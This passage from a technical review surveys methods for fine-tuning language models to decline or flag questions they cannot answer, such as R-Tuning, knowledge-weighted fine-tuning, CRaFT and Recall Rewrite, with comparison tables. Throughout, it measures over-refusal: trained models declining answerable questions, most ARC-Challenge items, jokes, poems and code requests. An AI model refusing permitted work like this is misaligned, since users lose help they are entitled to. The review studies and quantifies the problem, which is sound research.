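MaybeKnown questions should keep their answers in most applications, especially since they are the best examples to train on. The choice is harder for WeaklyKnown questions. Keeping their answers causes some forgetting in long training runs, and the model will usually get such questions wrong anyway. Relabelling them would make sense wherever errors do even slight harm, but it would also train the model to decline some questions it can sometimes answer. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled only Unknown examples, so their experiment does not show whether WeaklyKnown examples should be relabelled too.

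A developer whose users have different needs can choose the cut-off after training, without having to retrain the model. Cheng and colleagues combined the training sets from all ten possible cut-offs and put a confidence level in front of each question to indicate how cautious the model should be.

### A fixed phrase or graded wording

Early work also tried letting a model express doubt while still answering. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the base model each training question once. They kept the reference answer in every target, then added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. Users can then see the model's guess along with the warning.

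They also tested a version that replaced the answers to missed questions with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is impossible to know". On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA 13B then answered 44.0% of the test questions and got 87.1% of those right. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, right answers fell from 66.5% to 38.3% of all questions, and wrong answers fell from 33.5% to 5.7%. The model therefore lost one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, about five times the rate in Gekhman and colleagues' test.

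In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) compared several ways of writing the training answers for Llama 2 13B Chat, a model already fine-tuned for conversation. They trained it on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right. The simplest version paired known questions with a right answer and the others with a fixed apology. Two other versions also put a graded statement of confidence before each known answer, one in numbers ("I'm about 90% confident") and the other in words. A fourth version, Multisample, used all ten samples as separate training examples and replaced only the wrong ones with the apology, so a question the model got right nine times out of ten appeared with nine answers and one apology.

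In the table below, prudence is the share of questions the model declined out of those it did not answer correctly before or after training. Over-caution is the share it declined out of those it answered correctly before training. The last column covers 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known.

| Method | Prudence, TriviaQA | Over-caution, TriviaQA | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Prudence, 2023 papers |
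|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% | 0% |
| Prompt that allows declining | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% | 28.9% |
| Fixed apology | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% | 34.2% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| Confidence in numbers | 61.1% | 12.4% | 69.8% | 87.3% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% | 86.2% |

The models trained on the graded versions declined far more of the questions about 2023 papers than the model trained on the fixed apology, although all three were trained to give the apology to the same questions. Perhaps a model gets more practice at judging its confidence when it has to state it before every answer, but Yang and colleagues did not test this.

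Their results also support relabelling as a protection against forgetting. On 1,000 questions that the original model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 87.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, in which about a quarter of the training questions were unfamiliar. With the fixed apology it fell only to 95.9%. (This measure gives credit for a right answer even if the model also expresses doubt.)

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains a small LoRA adapter and one extra output layer to produce a confidence score separately from the answer, partly because full fine-tuning for honesty can make a model worse at answering questions. A developer can choose the confidence cut-off after training.

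### Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning

The methods so far mostly divide questions into known and unknown. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) also changes how much the model learns from each example. Its method, knowledge-weighted fine-tuning, samples five answers to each question from the base model, with different solved examples in the prompt each time. A larger model, Gemma 3 12B, judges whether each answer matches the reference. If *k* is the fraction of right answers, the example's loss gets the weight

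w = (5*k* + 1)/6.

A fact the model always gets right has a weight of 1, and one it never gets right has a weight of 1/6. In the second case, the target is the reference answer followed by a special marker that means "I don't know". For example, when asked where the host of *Pressure Pad* was born, the trained model incorrectly answered "Glasgow, Scotland" and added the marker.

The paper compared this with a version of R-Tuning that used the same marker. Both started from Llama 3.2 3B and trained on general, medical and science questions. (The accuracy figures count an answer as right whether or not it has the marker.)

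| Measure | Method | HaluEval (general) | MedQA (medical) | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Ordinary fine-tuning | 31.0% | 20.4% | 62.7% |
| Accuracy | R-Tuning | 30.3% | 19.7% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy | Knowledge-weighted | 29.8% | 18.5% | 62.6% |
| Right answers marked "I don't know" | R-Tuning | 50.2% | 75.3% | 44.4% |
| Right answers marked "I don't know" | Knowledge-weighted | 11.4% | 21.6% | 3.7% |
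| Wrong answers marked "I don't know" | R-Tuning | 89.5% | 89.6% | 73.7% |
| Wrong answers marked "I don't know" | Knowledge-weighted | 56.1% | 51.1% | 22.2% |

Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning marks far fewer right answers as uncertain than R-Tuning does, but it also leaves many more wrong ones unmarked. If users ignore every marked answer, the knowledge-weighted model gives them right answers to 26.4% of HaluEval questions and wrong answers to 30.8%, against 15.1% and 7.3% for R-Tuning. It is therefore better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good. On SciQ, it is better as long as the harm is less than about 1.2 times the good.

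Better labels, rather than the weights, seem to account for most of the reduction in needless doubt. With equal weights, the model still marked only 22.3% of its right answers on HaluEval, less than half as many as R-Tuning did. The method of checking answers also matters. On a sample of HaluEval answers, exact matching matched a human judge's verdict 63% of the time, and Gemma did so 93% of the time. Scores based on exact matching made two thirds of the HaluEval questions appear completely unfamiliar, compared with just under half when Gemma judged. The model trained with the exact-matching scores marked 25.4% of its right answers, presumably because some facts had been labelled as unknown when the model had only phrased them differently.

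*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps the reference answer next to the marker, so the model still trains on unfamiliar facts, although at a sixth of the full weight used in R-Tuning's main version. This training may still make the model forget other facts, but the paper does not measure forgetting. Replacing the whole answer with the marker would avoid training on unfamiliar facts, but it reduced accuracy on HaluEval from 29.8% to 21.2%, so the paper favors keeping the answer. However, the paper's combined score implies that the replacement version gave unmarked wrong answers to only about 15% of the questions, half as many as the version that kept the answer.

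The marker itself also lowers accuracy. Average accuracy was 37.0% with the full method, 39.2% when the researchers kept the weights but removed the marker, and 38.0% with ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why models decline questions they can answer

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, call this problem over-refusal. They cite results from Cheng and colleagues in which relabelling reduced the share of correct answers from 45.1% to 28.6% on TriviaQA and from 24.7% to 15.9% on Natural Questions. They propose two causes.

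Two questions with nearly the same internal representation can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off for answering "I don't know". The model then has to answer one and decline the other when it has little to tell them apart, and it may end up declining both.

"I don't know" labels are based on what the model could answer before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changes what it can answer. Zhu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the MMLU questions it did best on, then tested it on the rest of the data. Of the questions whose correct letter had a probability below 50%, 69% improved. An "I don't know" label on such a question may be out of date before training ends.

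Outdated labels could also explain why R-Tuning lost so many correct answers on ParaRel. The base model answered 41.5% of the test questions correctly, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 66.5%. If the training questions were similar, the model could answer many of those labelled as unfamiliar, or guess them well, once it had learned the format. Probing the model with solved examples in the prompt, as SliCK does, should reduce this mislabelling.

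Zhu and colleagues propose CRaFT, which starts with a short trial run on well-known questions. It removes low-scoring questions whose scores improve during the trial. Among the remaining low-scoring questions, it changes the answers to "I don't know" for those on which the model is least certain. It keeps the original answers to the known questions on which the model is most certain. They report better overall performance than ordinary relabelling, but this selection tends to leave out partly known facts, which are the most useful to train on.

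The number of "I don't know" examples matters as well, because the model's sense of familiarity is imperfect. Let π be the share of training examples with that target, and let *s* be whatever internal signal of familiarity the model uses. The probability of "I don't know" that minimises the training loss is

P("I don't know" | s) = π f_u(s) / [π f_u(s) + (1 − π) f_k(s)],

where f_u(s) and f_k(s) are how common the signal is among unfamiliar and familiar questions. Suppose a signal is twice as common among familiar questions. If half of the training examples are unfamiliar, the model should decline with a probability of one third. If 80% are unfamiliar, the probability rises to two thirds. A training set with many more unfamiliar questions than users will ask should therefore make a model too cautious, even if every label is correct.

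Using a single fixed phrase to decline may add to the problem. A model may split its probability of answering between two answers, while all its probability of declining goes to that one phrase. If "I don't know" has a probability of 40%, "Punta Gorda" 35% and "Belmopan" 25%, a model that picks the most probable reply will decline, even though the two answers total 60%.

Other fine-tuning can make over-refusal worse. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used CRaFT to teach models to decline unfamiliar questions and a separate method to teach them to refuse harmful requests. Teaching safety refusals first substantially reduced the models' correct answers, while teaching them second preserved those answers. Preference training after SFT can reduce over-refusal. Cheng and colleagues trained their model to prefer a right answer to "I don't know" on questions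 it knew, and "I don't know" to a wrong answer on the others. The model then declined fewer questions that it knew. In reinforcement learning, changing the reward for abstaining can adjust the same trade-off between wrong answers and over-refusal.

### Does the model learn its limits or a habit of refusing?

Gao and colleagues, who developed KARL, argue that this kind of SFT makes models memorise patterns of refusal instead of learning where their knowledge ends. They say the models therefore refuse too often and do badly on new kinds of question.

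Memorisation alone cannot explain the results on questions similar to the training data, because the model trained on random labels in Kang and colleagues' control did not learn to single out unfamiliar questions. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* found that on new test questions, the marker appeared steadily less often the better the base model knew the answer. Yang and colleagues respond to the suspicion that the model learned a shortcut by pointing to their gains on three datasets that differ from the training data.

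The criticism is stronger when the test questions differ more from the training questions. Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on Natural Questions with a version of R-Tuning that replaced uncertain answers with "I don't know". They tested it on the same dataset, other trivia, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice science questions (ARC-Challenge). If a right answer earns one point, R-Tuning scores better than ordinary fine-tuning when a wrong answer loses more points than the last column shows.

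| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning: right / wrong | R-Tuning: right / declined / wrong | R-Tuning accuracy when it answers | Break-even cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 40.0 / 60.0% | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4% | 57% | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 70.2 / 29.8% | 55.4 / 35.9 / 8.7% | 86% | 0.70 |
| BioASQ | 53.4 / 46.6% | 27.9 / 65.6 / 6.5% | 81% | 0.64 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.6 / 22.4% | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9% | 84% | 3.3 |

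On trivia and biomedical questions, the R-Tuning model was much more accurate on the questions it chose to answer than the ordinary model was on all of them, so it had learned something general about which questions it could answer. On ARC-Challenge, it declined 88% of the questions for very little gain in accuracy. It got 84% of the rest right, while the ordinary model would have got about 78% right if it had declined the same number at random.

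Tests that contain only unanswerable questions hide this problem, because a model that declines everything would score 100%. Zhang and colleagues called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, partly because LLaMA 13B declined 96 to 98% of questions with false premises, invented concepts or no definite answer. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* also tested answerable questions. Its version of R-Tuning put the marker on all the questions about invented concepts and on 94% of the answerable ones from the same dataset. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning put it on 67% of the questions about invented concepts and 50% of the answerable ones. Becker and colleagues found a similar trade-off with longer training answers.

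On SelfAware, another of these datasets, the knowledge-weighted model marked 42% of the answerable questions but only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Some of the markers on answerable questions were appropriate, since a model with 3 billion parameters can't answer them all correctly. The low figure for unanswerable questions suggests that recognising a missing fact is different from recognising that a question has no answer. For example, one SelfAware question asks what gives life to high-energy particles. All its words are familiar, so a model that relies on familiarity is unlikely to mark it.

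A signal of familiarity should fail in the same way on wrong answers that come from real associations, such as naming BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated these errors from those unconnected with what the model knows about the subject. Training a model to refuse on 1,000 examples of the unconnected errors generalized well to new ones, which have similar internal representations. But the model refused only 28% of the questions that led to errors from real associations, and a second training set-up reached at most 33%.

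Refusal can also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. The model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that SFT has the same weakness. It is still a reason to test a relabelled model with the prompts its users will write.

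## How should long training answers treat claims the model does not know?

The best-tested approach is to remove claims that the base model cannot recall from each training answer, and to replace the answer with a refusal only when too little is left. Models trained this way make far fewer false statements but also fewer true ones, and much of their improvement on biography scores comes from refusing to write about obscure people.

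Replacing the whole training answer with "I don't know" makes sense for a question with one short answer, but a long answer usually mixes known and unknown claims. Becker and colleagues split the volunteer-written answers in their training data, taken from the Open Assistant collection, into 64,301 atomic claims, an average of 18.5 per answer. By their test, about 13% of these claims were unknown to the base model, Qwen 3 4B, but about two thirds of the answers contained at least one unknown claim. Replacing all those answers with "I don't know" would have turned most of the training set into refusals.

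### One answer, step by step

Becker and colleagues call their main method Recall Rewrite. Suppose a training example pairs a request for a biography of Ernest Holmes with the target "Ernest Holmes, who was born in Lincoln, Maine, in 1887, founded Science of Mind."

1. **Split.** A stronger model, called the teacher (here GPT-5 mini), splits the answer into atomic claims: Holmes founded Science of Mind, was born in 1887, and was born in Lincoln, Maine. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, always stay in the answer.
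2. **Probe.** The teacher writes five differently worded questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice at temperature 0.5. The teacher then labels each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it, or unrelated to it.
3. **Remove.** A claim stays if at least two of its five questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. (A question can count towards both totals, because it has two answers.)
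4. **Rewrite.** The teacher rewrites the answer without the removed claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

Suppose the base model names Holmes as the founder of Science of Mind in all ten answers and gives 1887 as his birth year in all but two, which both answer the same question. Both claims stay in the training target. The model names Lincoln as his birthplace in seven answers, but the three wrong answers are to three different questions, so that claim is removed. The new target is "Ernest Holmes, who was born in 1887, founded Science of Mind."

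The rule is strict about facts that a model recalls inconsistently. Let p be the chance that an answer supports the claim, and suppose that every other answer contradicts it. A question then has no contradicting answer with probability p², and the claim stays if this is true of at least three of the five questions:

P(stays) = Σ_{i=3}^{5} C(5, i) (p²)^i (1 − p²)^(5−i)

This is 95% for p = 0.9, 48% for p = 0.7 and 10% for p = 0.5. SliCK would almost certainly class all three facts as Known. Recall Rewrite therefore removes many partly known facts, which Gekhman and colleagues found most useful to train on. It removes fewer claims when the other answers are unrelated to the claim instead of contradicting it.

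In one example from the training data, the answer included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. The claim was true, but the base model could not recall it. All ten of its answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. The teacher deleted the sentence with the 85% figure and kept the rest.

### Letting the model write its own targets

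A simpler way to avoid unknown claims is to have the base model write the training answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first tried this on biographies with Llama 2 7B. The model wrote biographies of 500 people, once with retrieved documents in the prompt and once without. On the 183 people in the test set, the documents raised the share of true claims from 39% to 55%. But when the model wrote without documents after fine-tuning, it was slightly less accurate if it had been trained on the biographies written with documents (35.7%) than on those written without them (37.9%).

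That gap is small for 183 biographies, but the gap in preference optimisation was much larger. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when Lin and colleagues trained the model to prefer document-based biographies to its own, and rose to 41.6% when they trained it to prefer the more accurate of its own biographies. The document-based texts may also have differed in style, so unfamiliar facts may not explain the whole gap.

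For general instructions, FLAME keeps the human answer when a prompt does not call for facts. For prompts that do, the base model sees five similar prompts with human answers, then writes ten answers that become the training targets. Conservative reward models also involve training on the model's own text. With Llama 2 70B, FLAME reduced false claims per biography from 26.8 to 19.5 and true ones from 21.1 to 19.9. Its replies to general instructions were about as helpful as before, with a judge preferring them 51% of the time.

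FLAME has two weaknesses. It discards facts in the human answer that the model knew but did not mention in its own answer. It can also train the model to fabricate, because the model's own answers about obscure people are often fabricated.

Becker and colleagues address the second weakness with a method they call Evidence Rewrite. The base model writes an answer and then a longer, more detailed version. GPT-4o mini checks each claim in the longer version against Wikipedia and rewrites the answer using only the claims Wikipedia supports. This removes false claims, but it would also keep claims the model guessed correctly without knowing them.

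### Cutting or flagging uncertain claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, start from the human answer, as Recall Rewrite does, but ask the model no questions. Their method, UNIT, estimates what the base model knows from the probabilities it assigns to the words of the answer. For each token in a claim, they take the model's most probable alternatives. A second model sorts these into tokens that keep the meaning, tokens that contradict it, and tokens that change the subject. The token's score is

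c = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradicting)],

and the claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its tokens' scores.

Suppose that after "Ernest Holmes was born in", the model gives 1887 a probability of 40%, other years 40% in total, and place names 20%. The calculation excludes the place names, so 1887 scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If every other token in the claim scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.5.

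This takes less computation than asking ten questions per claim, but the score depends on the wording and on what comes earlier in the answer. For example, a model may easily predict "Maine" after "Lincoln" even if it could not have named the town. Wu and colleagues also treat the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar, so the method flags the same share for a strong model as for a weak one.

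One version of UNIT removes uncertain claims from the training answers and has a language model rewrite them. Wu and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on eight mixtures of long human-written answers. This raised the share of true claims in biographies in all 16 comparisons, by 3 to 21 points. For Llama trained on the full set of one dataset, LFRQA, the share rose from 50% to 71%. Llama's answers also became less informative in every comparison, according to a judge that ignored whether they were true, while the results for Qwen's informativeness were mixed.

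The other version keeps the whole answer and adds a list of the claims the model is unsure about, so that users can check them. Wu and colleagues scored the trained models by averaging the share of false claims they flagged and the share of true claims they left unflagged. The models scored between 50% and 55%, where random flagging would score 50%. Flagging claims directly by their uncertainty scores, with the best possible cut-off, would have scored only 57 to 66%. Much of the problem is therefore that uncertainty is a weak guide to whether a claim is true.

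### Comparing the methods on one model

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the same dataset with each kind of target, using the version of UNIT that removes claims. They then requested 500 biographies and checked the claims against Wikipedia. The published score is the average share of true claims per biography, and a refusal counts as 100%. With 252 refusals, the Recall Rewrite model's score of 76.4 therefore corresponds to

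(500 × 76.4 − 252 × 100) / 248 ≈ 52

on the biographies it wrote. The last column below applies the same correction to every model, and the counts of false claims are calculated from the published percentages.

| Training targets | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Published score | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 34.1 | 34 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 33.4 | 33 |
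| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 43.1 | 43 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 39.9 | 39 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 76.4 | 52 |

These counts combine forgetting and fabrication, although most false claims about obscure people are presumably fabrications.

FLAME did not help here, perhaps because a model with 4 billion parameters writes much less accurate biographies than the 70-billion-parameter model Lin and colleagues used. UNIT removed about a third of the false claims while losing almost no true ones, so it is better than ordinary training even if a false claim does very little harm. Recall Rewrite produced about 2,500 fewer true claims than UNIT and 4,100 fewer false ones, so it is the better choice if a false claim does more than about 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good.

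Even the comparison of 52 with 34 overstates how much the writing improved, because the Recall Rewrite model declined the hardest requests. For the 248 people it wrote about, 56% of its claims were true, compared with 49% for the model trained on human answers when writing about the same people. Most of the rest of the gain came from refusals, which, by subtraction, left out about 1,400 true claims and about 5,100 false ones.

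Some of those 1,400 true claims had little value, since the fact-checker can mark a generic statement as true even when the biography describes somebody who does not exist. One of the refusals was about Maja Jager, a Danish archer. The model trained on human answers had described her as a Swedish singer who won *The Voice*.

The trade-off was different on WildHalu, a test with 500 topics from areas such as computing, culture and geography. The ordinary model's claims were true 77% of the time. Recall Rewrite raised this to 84%, but lost about 1,900 true claims to avoid 1,300 false ones. It is therefore better than the ordinary model only if a false claim does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a true claim does good, and better than UNIT only if it does more than about 2.7 times as much.

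Recall Rewrite sometimes removes only false details. The ordinary model's paragraph on the Brandenburg Gate contained six false claims, including the wrong dates and building material, while the Recall Rewrite model's shorter paragraph contained none. But the Recall Rewrite model also refused to describe Lovenox, a drug against blood clots, even though all 21 of the ordinary model's claims about it were true. When the Recall Rewrite model does guess, its claims are no more accurate than the ordinary model's. For example, it described the Pokémon Glaceon in detail, and 15 of its 22 claims were false.

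### Unknown claims seem to suppress refusals

The methods in this comparison differ in several ways at once, so Becker and colleagues also ran a more controlled test of Recall Rewrite on Qwen 3 4B. They built three training sets with the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the proportion of known claims among the factual claims in the answers. These are the results on the 500 biographies:

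| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Refusals | Published score | Score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 69.9 | 47 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 38.7 | 37 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 38.4 | 38 |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the one whose other answers contained no unknown claims learned to refuse often.

The default-answer hypothesis predicts roughly this result. When the answers contain only known claims, the refusals are nearly the only unfamiliar examples, so the best blind guess is to refuse. When the answers contain unknown claims, those answers become unfamiliar examples too, and refusals make up only 302 of 2,079 (15%), so the best blind guess is usually to answer. This also explains why moving from 50% to 0% known claims made so little difference, since the answers contain unknown claims in both cases.

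The hypothesis predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. A model that copied the frequencies exactly would refuse about 15% of unfamiliar requests, but these two models refused only 3% and 1% of the biography requests, even though most were about unfamiliar people.

The three sets also differed in the number of claims per answer. Having three fewer claims probably does not explain the drop in refusals from 214 to 13, but it could affect how much detail the model gives. A more serious concern is that unknown claims are probably more often dates, figures and names, so the model may have learned from them to write detailed answers, whether or not it knew the details. The result supports the default-answer account, but it comes from one model and one dataset, and it does not separate the effect of what the model knew from the effects of other differences between the answers.

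The number of refusals in the training data also matters. When Becker and colleagues kept the known claims but used only 100 refusals, the model refused 66 biographies, and its score without refusals was 42, about the same as UNIT's. Recall Rewrite's advantage over UNIT therefore seems to depend on training with enough refusals. Even so, this model refused far more biographies than the one trained on three times as many refusals but on answers in which half the claims were unknown, which refused 13.

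### Side effects

Becker and colleagues used UnknownBench to test whether the models refuse the right questions. It has three sets of questions, each half answerable and half unanswerable. The figures below for answerable questions are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Why the unanswerable questions have no answer | Unanswerable questions refused, ordinary training → Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused, ordinary training → Recall Rewrite |
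|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% → 64% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% → 66% | 12% → 27% |
| Nouns replaced with invented ones | 51% → 79% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite caught more unanswerable questions in every set but refused about twice as many answerable ones. Overall accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points in the two sets with invented concepts and fell by 2 points on questions with false premises. Some refusals of answerable questions were probably sensible.

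The model's general abilities hardly changed. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell from 69.8 to 68.9. The largest drop, from 57.5% to 54.3% on instruction following, came entirely from refusals. The model refused 30 of the 541 requests, mostly for things like jokes and poems, which need few or no facts. It probably learned this from its training data, where the teacher had answered "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal.

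The teacher made other unnecessary refusals. Of the 302 refusals it wrote, 7 replaced answers that had lost no claims, and 114 replaced answers that had lost at most a quarter of their factual claims. Almost a third of the 302 replaced answers that contained computer code. Becker and colleagues suggest forbidding refusals when no claims have been removed, which would prevent only the 7 clearest cases.

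Badly chosen questions also caused some claims to be removed. One training answer included the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. All five questions about it asked for both the city and the year. The base model gave the right year in nine of its ten answers but named the wrong city in three, each for a different question, so the claim was removed. Yet the model passed the test on a separate claim that the capital moved from Kraków to Warsaw in 1596. About a fifth of all removed claims had too few supporting answers but no contradicting ones.

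### Cost and the teacher model

Running GPT-5 mini on all 3,468 examples cost $43.98, or about 1.3 cents each. At that rate, a million similar examples would cost roughly $12,700, and the base model would also have to produce more than 100 million short answers. Of the $43.98, $27.64 went to writing the probing questions. A developer who switches to a new base model can reuse the claims and questions and pay again only for judging the answers and rewriting, about a third of the total.

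Becker and colleagues still consider Recall Rewrite too expensive to apply to all fine-tuning data. They also warn that the teacher's biases can affect which claims it selects, the questions it writes about them, and how it phrases the rewritten answers. The teacher can also change an answer's content. After a claim about one feature of the Rust programming language was removed, the teacher rewrote the code in the answer to avoid that feature.

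The teacher knows more than the base model, so its rewriting could also add facts the base model doesn't know. The instructions to the teacher are meant to prevent this, and the base model's answers determine which claims stay. Training directly on a larger model's answers has neither safeguard. In *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, a 7-billion-parameter model gave 675 wrong answers to about 17,500 questions after one epoch of training on its own data, and 1,168 after training on data from a 13-billion-parameter model. But its right answers also rose, from 7,205 to 8,390, and its "I don't know" replies fell. The larger model's data was therefore the better choice unless a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good.

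### Released models

Fine-tuning on specialist texts ought to be especially risky, because these texts contain many facts that a general model has not learned. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026) compared models fine-tuned on scientific literature with the general models they came from. They asked each model for a 200-word paragraph on each of 2,500 topics, and then for references.

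The scientific models did slightly worse on average. Their median score for claims supported by a survey paper on the topic was 0.63, compared with 0.67 for the general models, and scores based on web searches showed a similar gap. The size of the change varied by pair. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fell from 0.67 to 0.61 after scientific training, while the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2 barely changed. Valid references became less common in every pair.

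This is weak evidence about unfamiliar examples because Abu Ahmad and colleagues did not test what the general models knew beforehand, and the models differed in training methods as well as data. When people checked a sample of the claims, their verdicts agreed with the survey-paper scores hardly more often than chance. Worse scores could also reflect forgetting, fabrication or errors in the training texts.

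Most released assistants also go through preference optimisation and reinforcement learning after SFT. Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with the official versions of OLMo 3 7B from each stage of this process:

| Version of OLMo 3 7B | Biographies refused | True claims in biographies | Share of biography claims that are true | WildHalu score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official, after SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 31% | 75.6 |
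| Official, after preference optimisation | 200 | 5,230 | 46% | 76.5 |
| Official, after reinforcement learning | 229 | 4,860 | 52% | 78.4 |
| SFT on Open Assistant answers | 3 | 5,347 | 37% | 75.8 |
| SFT with Recall Rewrite | 120 | 3,730 | 47% | 82.5 |

Recall Rewrite did best on WildHalu, even though it used only one stage of training and a small dataset. On biographies, the final official version refused more often than Recall Rewrite and still produced 1,100 more true claims. The official Qwen 3 4B assistant beat Recall Rewrite by more, producing more than twice as many true claims with a similar number of refusals. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the method, because the official versions used far more data. Nobody has tested whether starting with Recall Rewrite would improve the results of the later stages.

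Meta used a related approach for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) states the principle that training after pretraining should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge, citing Gekhman and colleagues. The developers took passages from the pretraining data and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each one, rather than checking the claims in existing answers. They then sampled several answers to each question and had the model judge them against the passage. When the answers were consistently informative but wrong, the model wrote a refusal to use in training.

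Meta's method is cheap because it needs no human-written answers or stronger teacher model. But every question is about text in the model's training data, so some refusals may concern facts the model has stored but fails to recall. Training it to refuse those questions would prevent false answers, but might also make it less likely to answer when it could recall the fact by reasoning first.
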